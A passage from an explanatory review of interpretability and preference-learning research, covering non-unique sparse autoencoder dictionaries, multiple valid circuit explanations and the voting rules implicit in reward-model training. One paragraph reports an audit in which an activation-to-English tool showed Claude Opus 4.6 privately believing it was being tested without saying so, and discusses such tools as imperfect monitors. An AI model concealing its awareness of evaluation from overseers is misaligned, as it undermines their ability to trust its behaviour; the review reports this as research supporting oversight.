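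In these tests, the experimenters knew the concepts because they had created them. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model, so it is harder to tell which assumption fits. Some evidence suggests that real models violate the common assumptions. For instance, they represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

### The same dictionary can give different codes

Most of these comparisons concern dictionaries, but researchers usually read the codes. In the three-entry example, two SAEs could have the same dictionary and still describe (2, 1) differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a general version of this by constructing a dictionary for which any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that uses different entries for some activations.

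They therefore measure the overlap between codes separately, as the number of entries active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. In the example, only "blue" is active in both codes, and three entries are active in at least one, so the overlap is one third. The dictionaries' similarity would be a perfect 1.

The ambiguity arises because the entries can cancel out. Subtracting one code from the other gives (1, 1, −1.41), and its reconstruction is (0, 0). Adding this combination to a code changes the code but not the reconstruction. A condition called the *restricted isometry property* rules out such combinations. It requires that, for every z with few enough active entries,

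(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. In other words, the reconstruction must be about as long as the code. For (1, 1, −1.41), the squared length of the code is 4 and that of the reconstruction is 0, so the dictionary fails for any δ below 1.

Checking every combination in a dictionary with thousands of entries is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version of the condition that covers only the combinations that arise when we compare codes for real data. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the entries, if both satisfy this condition and have a small enough reconstruction error, and if the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of entries. While translating the proof into a language that a computer can check, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they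 found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

They also changed the TopK SAE itself in three ways. They allowed negative numbers in the code, so the dictionary doesn't need separate entries for opposite directions. They added a penalty that discourages similarity between entries that are likely to be active together. And they gave the encoder five steps instead of one to search for a better code. The table shows the results on Pythia 160M as they added these changes one by one.

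| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| With negative numbers | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

Allowing negative numbers produced all the gain in overlap. The penalty, which comes most directly from the theory, reduced overlap on this model but raised overlap from 52% to 59% on a vision model. The five-step encoder gave the most accurate reconstruction but the least consistent codes. On simple artificial data, the full set of changes raised overlap from 11% to 99.7%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution on real activations.

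The condition may also be hard to meet. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), language models probably can't avoid having many features that point in similar directions. It describes a more drastic approach, in which researchers fine-tune the language model together with the SAE while keeping the dictionary entries close to perpendicular. This makes the codes unique, but they describe the modified model rather than the original.

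Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler regularizer, a penalty on the SAE's squared weights. On a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, it raised the share of working entries that passed the strict test across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But most of the dictionary stopped working, and in one SAE only 1,699 of 16,384 entries still worked. The number of entries that passed therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small one without the penalty to check.

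### Unstable entries in a stable space

Two dictionaries that disagree may still describe the same thing in different ways, just as we can give a position on a map by its distances north and east or by its distances along two other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something similar happens in SAEs.

They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed, and checked how often each entry's decoder direction reappeared with a cosine of at least 0.7. About half of the entries, which they called stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10%, which they called unstable, reappeared in no more than 5%. Together, the unstable entries occupied about 60% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The space that the unstable entries occupied in one run was a good approximation of the space they occupied in other runs, even though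 the individual entries were different.

To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. The entries they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions could describe the same plane. This shows that the explanation is possible, but the researchers don't claim it accounts for every unstable entry in a real model.

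*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation for concepts that vary continuously. If a model represents the days of the week around a circle, several dictionaries can cover the circle equally well by dividing it in different places. Changing a single dictionary entry is often a poor way to control a model, perhaps because the change can push the activation off the circle.

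The unstable entries in GPT-2 were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than deleting a quarter as many stable entries. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the most stable entries from several runs into a new dictionary. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

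Checking stability can reveal problems that a convincing description hides. Few entries were stable in SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, yet automatically generated descriptions could still score well. However, all 96 SAEs in the main experiment had the same dictionary size and sparsity rule. An entry like "blue square" could appear in all of them because those settings favour combinations, and could disappear in a smaller dictionary.

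## Can one network have several correct mechanistic explanations?

Even a perfect dictionary of features would not explain how a network produces its outputs. A *mechanistic explanation* also has to specify which parts of the network compute those outputs and what procedure they carry out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "where" and the "what". The "where" is a *circuit*, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that leads from input to output. The "what" is an algorithm, with a mapping from the neurons' activations to the values of the algorithm's variables.

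Both can be ambiguous even in a tiny network. Suppose a network computes the XOR function, so it takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its formula gives a negative value, and a final output above 0.25 counts as "yes".

| Input (x, y) | P = x + y | Q = x + y − 1 | R = x − y | S = y − x | Output = P/2 − Q + R/2 + S/2 |
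|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete R and S, the outputs become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so every answer is still right. The same happens if we delete P and Q instead. The first pair computes "at least one, but not both", and the second computes "x without y, or y without x". Of the 15 possible sets of neurons, six give the right answer every time.

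The meaning of a single neuron can be ambiguous too. In the full network, we can count neuron P as "on" when its value is 1 or more, so that it represents "x or y". We can also count it as "on" only when its value is 2, so that it represents "x and y". Both readings are compatible with what the other neurons do.

### The tests an explanation has to pass

The basic test for a circuit is its error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network. The mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables must also be consistent, meaning that running part of the network and then mapping its activations gives the same result as mapping first and then running the algorithm.

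A stricter test is the *interchange intervention*. Researchers replace an activation with its value from a different input, make the matching change in the proposed algorithm, and check whether the two outputs still agree. Suppose our explanation is that the full network computes "at least one, but not both", with P representing "at least one" and Q representing "both". On the input (0, 1), we change P to 0, its value for (0, 0). The algorithm outputs "no", but the network still outputs "yes" because S contributes 0.5. The explanation therefore fails, even though P and Q have zero error as a circuit.

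### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits with zero error, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might implement it. They tried only two algorithms, but found mappings for both, 159 in all, that passed every interchange test. In total, this one network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

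As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

However, networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations than those that learned only one, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn a great many tasks, so they may leave less room for alternatives than a network that computes only XOR. XOR also has just four possible inputs, so an explanation has very few cases to match. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

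### Different circuits for the same task in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a search for circuits repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the models had to continue by copying the sixth.

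The search algorithm, ACDC, removes a connection between two model components if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it on words from four frequency bands and on a mixture, three times each with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits for words from different frequency bands shared 37% of their combined connections, and two circuits from the same band shared only 38%. Most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words therefore came from the search and the particular words. Circuits from the same band also worked equally well on each other's test prompts.

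Connections found in only one condition helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own. If rare words needed their own mechanism, the connections found only for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Keeping only the connections common to all five conditions reduced accuracy, but keeping those found in at least three recovered at least 99% of the loss in every model except the smallest. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

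To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, deleting one set of components disabled copying and deleting a different set disabled recall. The method found different circuits for the two rules, and the connections specific to one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule.

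This is good evidence that different circuit diagrams need not mean different mechanisms, but weaker evidence that the copying task has only one mechanism, since P and Q also give the same answers as R and S. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal states between frequency bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. However, they swapped the whole state at the final word, and this worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. The swap therefore shows that the bands represent answers similarly, but not that they compute them the same way.

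### How many neurons does an answer need?

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In one demonstration, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

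Each question had two steps. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" first requires identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from asking the first step alone. The model then ranked the first step's answer above the correct one on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

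The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the two answers' scores before the intervention. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases with a gap below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. The counts also cover only subsets of 12 preselected neurons, so there may be more alternatives elsewhere in the model.

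### What decides which explanation researchers report

The most obvious selection rule is to prefer the smallest circuit. In the four-neuron network, this reduces six circuits to two, but those two are the same size. Méloux and colleagues also found that the rule could not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. ACDC doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. It removes connections one at a time, and when either of two routes would be enough, removing one makes the other essential, even if the other is larger.

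The result also depends on how researchers "remove" a neuron. They can set its activation to zero (*zero ablation*), use its average value (*mean ablation*) or copy its value from another input (*resampling*). Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but copying their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed that constant signal, but the neurons apparently held no information about any particular city. Unlike zero ablation, which tests whether the model depends on a neuron at all, resampling tests only whether it depends on what varies between inputs.

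The choice of ablation method also affects the copying results. Under resampling, connections found in only one condition helped that condition about 2 or 3 percentage points more than the others. This advantage almost disappeared under zero ablation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling. But zero ablation left the three largest models barely able to copy, so there was little advantage to detect. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. There may therefore be a small amount of real specialisation.

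The results also depend on the choice of threshold. If the four-neuron network needed an output above 0.6 to answer "yes", its four answers would stay the same, but only the full network would pass the circuit test. For the Pythia models, moving ACDC's threshold up or down one step changed the circuits' size by a factor of two or three, but barely affected how well the connections transferred between conditions.

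Finally, researchers choose whether to describe a circuit at the level of components or connections. Some evaluate a circuit by keeping only the connections that the search selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. For the connections common to all five conditions in the largest Pythia model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with the second method. A circuit can therefore appear to contain nearly all the components it needs even when its selected connections are not enough to perform the task.

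### Is there one true decomposition?

Some researchers hope that better methods will remove the ambiguity by finding a network's natural parts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that these parts are the network's own neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay containing the 18-neuron demonstration, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also finds that neurons' behaviour is predictable and easy to describe briefly.

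If they are right, researchers may not need to choose among sparse autoencoder dictionaries that change with the random seed. But agreeing on which parts of the network to study would not produce a unique explanation. Yavuz studied individual neurons and still found separate groups that could each change the same answer.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real than the other. On this view, a larger dictionary that splits a feature into narrower ones is not necessarily flawed. The best decomposition depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

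This answers the worry about explanations at different levels, but not the one that Méloux and colleagues raise. They found contradictory explanations even with the level and purpose fixed, so appealing to levels doesn't settle whether P represents "x or y" or "x and y".

A third position is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this third position reasonable if researchers state what the explanation is for.

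Explanations may agree only on the inputs that someone has tested. For the input (2, 1), the four-neuron network answers "no". P and Q alone also answer "no", but R and S alone answer "yes". For (2, 0), the network answers "yes", as do R and S alone, but P and Q alone answer "no". Either explanation is good enough for inputs of 0 and 1, but neither is safe to use beyond them. Safety researchers often want to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so they have to test their explanations there too.

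### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose asking whether two networks share an explanation without first stating that explanation. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. By this standard, the two explanations of the four-neuron network are not equivalent, because a network with only P and Q fits just one of them.

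To apply the idea, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. If p is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

1 − |2p − 1|.

When the networks share an algorithm, each should be closer about half the time, so the score is near 1. When the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

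Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, but 0.01 when compared with counting networks. On a task that required language models to work out which of two people received something, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. These results match earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, and suggest that researchers could study a small Pythia model to learn about a larger one.

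The method still requires researchers to choose a circuit, because they have to know which components are safe to alter. Sun and Toneva used published circuits for the language models. They also define an explanation only relative to a chosen level of description, because they found that ignoring the level led to absurd results.

### Working without a complete explanation

Some leading teams no longer make a complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with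 safety within about 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

Lindsey doesn't present this as a response to non-unique explanations. A complete account has proved difficult, and practical tools have become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss signs of misbehaviour. Investigators also need to learn why models have taken harmful actions.

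One such tool translates activations directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported the finding.

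These descriptions also depend on a selection rule. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthfulness or readability, and many private codes could carry the same information as an English sentence. The descriptions are probably readable largely because both copies start as language models. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

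## Which voting rule is hidden in training on preferences?

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, partly because they want different things, such as a short answer or a thorough one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one true score and treats all disagreement as noise. When developers fit a single reward model to many people's comparisons, training turns conflicting opinions into one ranking, as a voting rule does. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function can act as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

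Social choice theory is the study of voting rules. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) explains how training on preferences differs from an election. Voters in an election choose from a short, fixed list of candidates, usually to pick a winner. In preference training, each person sees only a few of the endless possible responses, and the result is a score for any response, including ones that nobody has compared. Training therefore has to combine people's opinions and also extend them to new responses. According to Dai and Fleisig, researchers have concentrated almost entirely on extending them.

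### Bradley-Terry training counts wins

A response's Borda count is its average share of wins in comparisons with the other responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score, regardless of the others' scores.

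The proof is short. If we change one response's score r(y), the loss changes in proportion to the difference between the share of wins that the scores predict for y and the share it actually gets. At the lowest loss this difference is zero, so for every response y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y beats z),

where both averages run over all the responses z, and a response ties with itself. The right side is the Borda count. The left side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

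Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. We can fit Bradley-Terry scores to their comparisons and see what the scores predict.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
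|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 5 of 5 (100%) | 82% |
| Red or blue | 2 of 5 (40%) | 58% |
| Blue or green | 3 of 5 (60%) | 78% |

Red has 7 wins in total, blue has 6 and green has 2, so red gets the highest score, even though blue beats each of the others by 3 to 2. The predicted shares are wrong for every pair, but the errors cancel for each colour. For example, red's predicted shares are 82% against green and 58% against blue, while its actual shares are 100% and 40%, and both sets add up to 140%. More comparisons from the same people would not change the result.

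Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking players in tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford in 1957. All of them assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true, in which case the fitted scores match every pair and there is no conflict to resolve. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues published a version close to the modern theorem.

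Neither of the theorem's conditions holds exactly in practice. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and changing a network's weights to raise one response's score usually changes other scores too. The Borda count is therefore best seen as the rule that training would approach without these limits.

### The penalty that makes the scores unique

Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's Bradley-Terry scores doesn't change how well they fit, and sometimes no finite scores fit best. For example, if there are only two responses and everyone prefers the first, widening the gap between their scores always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve both problems by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which leaves exactly one best solution.

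Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalised scores satisfy

actual share of wins = λr(y) + predicted share of wins.

The right side still rises with r(y), so the ranking is still by Borda count. If we add the equations for all responses, the actual and predicted shares cancel, so the scores must sum to zero. With a very weak penalty, red, blue and green get scores of 0.62, 0.31 and −0.93.

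The penalty doesn't affect the order of the responses, but it can determine the size of the gaps between their rewards. When everyone prefers the first of two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues' objective gives a gap of about 2.1 with λ = 0.1 and about 3.9 with λ = 0.01. A language model trained on the reward with the larger gap would move further towards the preferred response, because the effect of KL-penalised training depends on the size of the gap.

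### Is the Borda count a good rule?

Red's win is easy to defend because nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable and penalises divisive ones, which seems reasonable for an assistant that has to give everyone the same answer. Halpern and colleagues also report the usual criticism that the rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the model should answer blue if a majority ranks blue first.

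A bigger problem is that the result depends on green, which nobody ranks first. If we remove green, blue beats red by 3 to 2 and gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about red or blue. Green helps red because all five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green. Red wins only when green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Developers usually get these responses from a language model, so how often that model produces each kind of response partly determines whose preferences win.

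Annotators can exploit this too. Suppose the two people who like red best actually prefer blue to green. If they answer honestly, blue beats red 8 wins to 7. If they pretend to prefer green to blue, red beats blue 7 to 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Dai and Fleisig are less worried about this when there are very many responses and the result is a score instead of a single winner. An annotator who sees only a few pairs would also struggle to work out which lies would help.

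### Majority labels and lotteries

Many developers simplify their data before training by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. Each comparison then counts as a complete win or loss, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many of the others it beats. Ranking responses this way is called the *Copeland rule*. In the colour example, blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue wins, and the simplification has reversed the result.

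Collecting only one label per pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that preference training respects majorities when each pair has one label. But that majority is just the one person who labeled the pair, and a different annotator might have chosen the other response.

The Copeland rule often produces ties. Take another group of five people:

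- Two rank red first, blue second and green third.
- Two rank green first, red second and blue third.
- One ranks blue first, green second and red third.

Red beats blue by 4 to 1, blue beats green by 3 to 2, and green beats red by 3 to 2. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the group's preferences form a loop, called a *Condorcet cycle*. Each colour beats exactly one other, so all three tie under the Copeland rule. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses such ties to argue for picking at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

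A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons. For the second group, it gives green 60% and red and blue 20% each. Every colour wins exactly half the time against this lottery, so no colour or mix of colours beats it on average.

| Rule | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Red | Red |
| Copeland rule | Blue | Three-way tie |
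| Maximal lottery | Blue every time | Green 60%, red 20%, blue 20% |

Developers can aim for a maximal lottery with a method called Nash learning from human feedback. A preference model predicts which of two responses people would choose, instead of giving each response a score. The language model then trains against an opponent, often a version of itself, until no opponent can produce responses that people would prefer to its own more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approximates a maximal lottery.

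If one response beats all the others, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so removing green makes no difference in the first group. If there is a cycle, the lottery randomizes among several responses instead of picking a single winner, which preserves some of the disagreement. The disadvantage is that two users may get different answers to the same question by chance. That seems fine for favourite colours, but harder to accept for whether the model should refuse a dangerous request. In practice, developers also add a KL penalty, so the model only approximates the lottery.

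### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer many times in slightly different words. The Borda count treats each version as a separate opponent, so the number of versions can affect the result. Suppose we add three more shades of blue to the first group's colours, and people are evenly split between the shades. Red now wins 52% of its comparisons on average and each blue wins 54%, so blue overtakes red. Adding three more shades of red instead would also make blue win, because that also reduces green's share of the comparisons.

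Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to *approximate clones* if adding a near-copy of a response barely changes the existing scores and the copy scores almost the same as the original. They prove that standard training lacks this property. To remedy this, they weight each response by the fraction of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data.

For example, suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

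To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and imitate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score, but adding near-copies put art ahead. With the weighted method, the average scores stayed about the same. Procaccia and colleagues designed this case to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is in real datasets.

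Calculating the weights requires measuring the distance between responses. The Paris test measured it using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent texts. The guarantee assumes that people's opinions change little between nearby responses, which may be false for two medical answers that differ only by the word "not".

The developer also has to decide which responses count as possible. With weights, red beats blue in the first group only if green's weight is above 0.2. That weight depends on how much of the chosen colour space lies closest to green, and no longer on how many shades of green are in the data. Weighting therefore replaces an accident of sampling with a choice that someone can at least examine. Maximal lotteries don't need these weights to ignore exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that even extremely close copies can change the lotteries.

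### When everyone agrees but the reward model does not

If everyone prefers one response to another, the first has the higher Borda count. But a reward model that can't score each response independently of the others may not score the first one higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features.

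To put numbers into their construction, suppose six responses have two features, formality and detail. Three have values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the other three are near-copies at (1.9, 1), (0.9, 1) and (−0.1, 0.05). Three quarters of people like formality and care even more about detail. The rest dislike formality and don't care about detail. Everyone compares every pair. The table shows how they score the response at (0, 0) and its near-copy.

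| | Weight on formality | Weight on detail | Score of (0, 0) | Score of (−0.1, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of people | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One quarter of people | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fitted reward model | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.07 |

Everyone prefers the near-copy, the larger group because it is more detailed and the smaller group because it is less formal, but the reward model gives it the lower score. Most of the comparisons are between responses that differ much more, and a large weight on formality with little weight on detail fits those well. The same two weights have to fit all the pairs, so the model fits the large differences and gets this small one wrong, even though everyone agrees on it.

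Ge and colleagues' proof covers a wide range of loss functions, including the one used in Bradley-Terry training. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds with the correct value. Ge and colleagues also show that using only the majority's choice for each pair doesn't solve the problem, because any such method with linear rewards must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

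One proposed alternative rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward could put in that position without reversing a unanimous preference. It returns the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. However, it assumes that a linear reward can describe each person's preferences.

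Making the reward model more flexible doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that rewards built from polynomials of limited degree can still reverse unanimous preferences. The proof is in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), whose latest version adds a counterexample proved with help from GPT-6. Choosing comparisons that cover all combinations of features evenly protects unanimous preferences, but not majority ones.

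Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each response's score differ from the linear formula by a correction, and look for the smallest corrections that respect both unanimous and majority preferences. These corrections aren't available for new responses, so they also developed a method that reduces the errors the linear formula makes on its own. On a dataset of real people's preferences, this method reversed about 16% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

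A more flexible reward model can face cyclic preferences that no set of scores fits perfectly. If people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each two thirds of the time, a perfect fit would need every score to be 0.69 higher than the next one round the circle. No scores can do this, because the differences round a circle must add up to zero. The cycle doesn't arise for a reward model whose features don't distinguish response 1 from response 3, but that model has to give both responses the same score.

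Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable loss is exactly the sum of the loss from failing to distinguish responses and the loss that arises because no set of scores fits the group's preferences. More detailed features reduce the first loss but can increase the second. In experiments with people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total. But this result is about prediction, and treating two responses as the same hides people's disagreement about them without settling it.

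These theorems show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Developers usually train a reward model's features along with its final weights, so a large network is far more flexible than the linear models in the proofs.

### The opponent and the reference model

The voting rule can also depend on settings in the later training of the language model. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies several institutions that each train a model on their own annotators' preferences. They don't share their data, but they can see how one another's models respond. In each round of training, an institution updates its model by

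new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(how often y beats the opponent / β).

The opponent supplies the responses that y has to beat. The opponent and the reference model can each be either fixed or an average of the models that the institution currently observes.

Vojnović gives an example with three institutions. One strongly prefers response A to response B, with a reward gap of 6. The other two slightly prefer B, with a gap of 1. Each institution's influence depends on how much attention the institutions give one another, and the one that prefers A has a quarter of the total.

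| Reference | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Each institution follows its own preferences |
| Average | Fixed | All choose A |
| Fixed | Average | The institutions influence one another but never agree |
| Average | Average | All choose B |

With an average reference and a fixed opponent, the institutions maximise a weighted sum of their rewards. A gets 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and B gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so A wins. If the opponent is also an average, only the chance of winning a comparison matters, so even the strongest preference can count for no more than a certain win. The first institution adds at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for A. The other two prefer B 73% of the time, which is 23 points above an even chance, so they add 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 for B, and B wins. In general, when the opponent is an average, the institutions' combined policy, averaged over many rounds, is close to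 a maximal lottery.

The first group of five people shows that the opponent matters even with one model. Suppose the model starts by giving each colour equally often, and each round uses the model's latest version as the reference. If the opponent always picks a colour at random, red wins most often, and the model ends up always answering red, as under the Borda count. If the opponent is the model's latest version, red gains on blue until green falls to a fifth of the answers. As green continues to disappear, blue overtakes red and eventually replaces it.

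With an average reference, an institution's weight in the collective decision is its influence divided by β, the strength of its KL penalty. Halving β therefore doubles the institution's weight. People usually choose β to keep training stable and would not expect it to change voting weight. One institution with a faulty reward model can also sway the whole network if the others give it enough attention.

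Most of these results are theoretical and assume that every update is exact. In a small experiment, Vojnović trained three language models on different qualities from a dataset of human ratings. With an average reference and a fixed opponent, they settled on the response that the weighted sum predicted.

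## Can comparisons show what a divided population wants?

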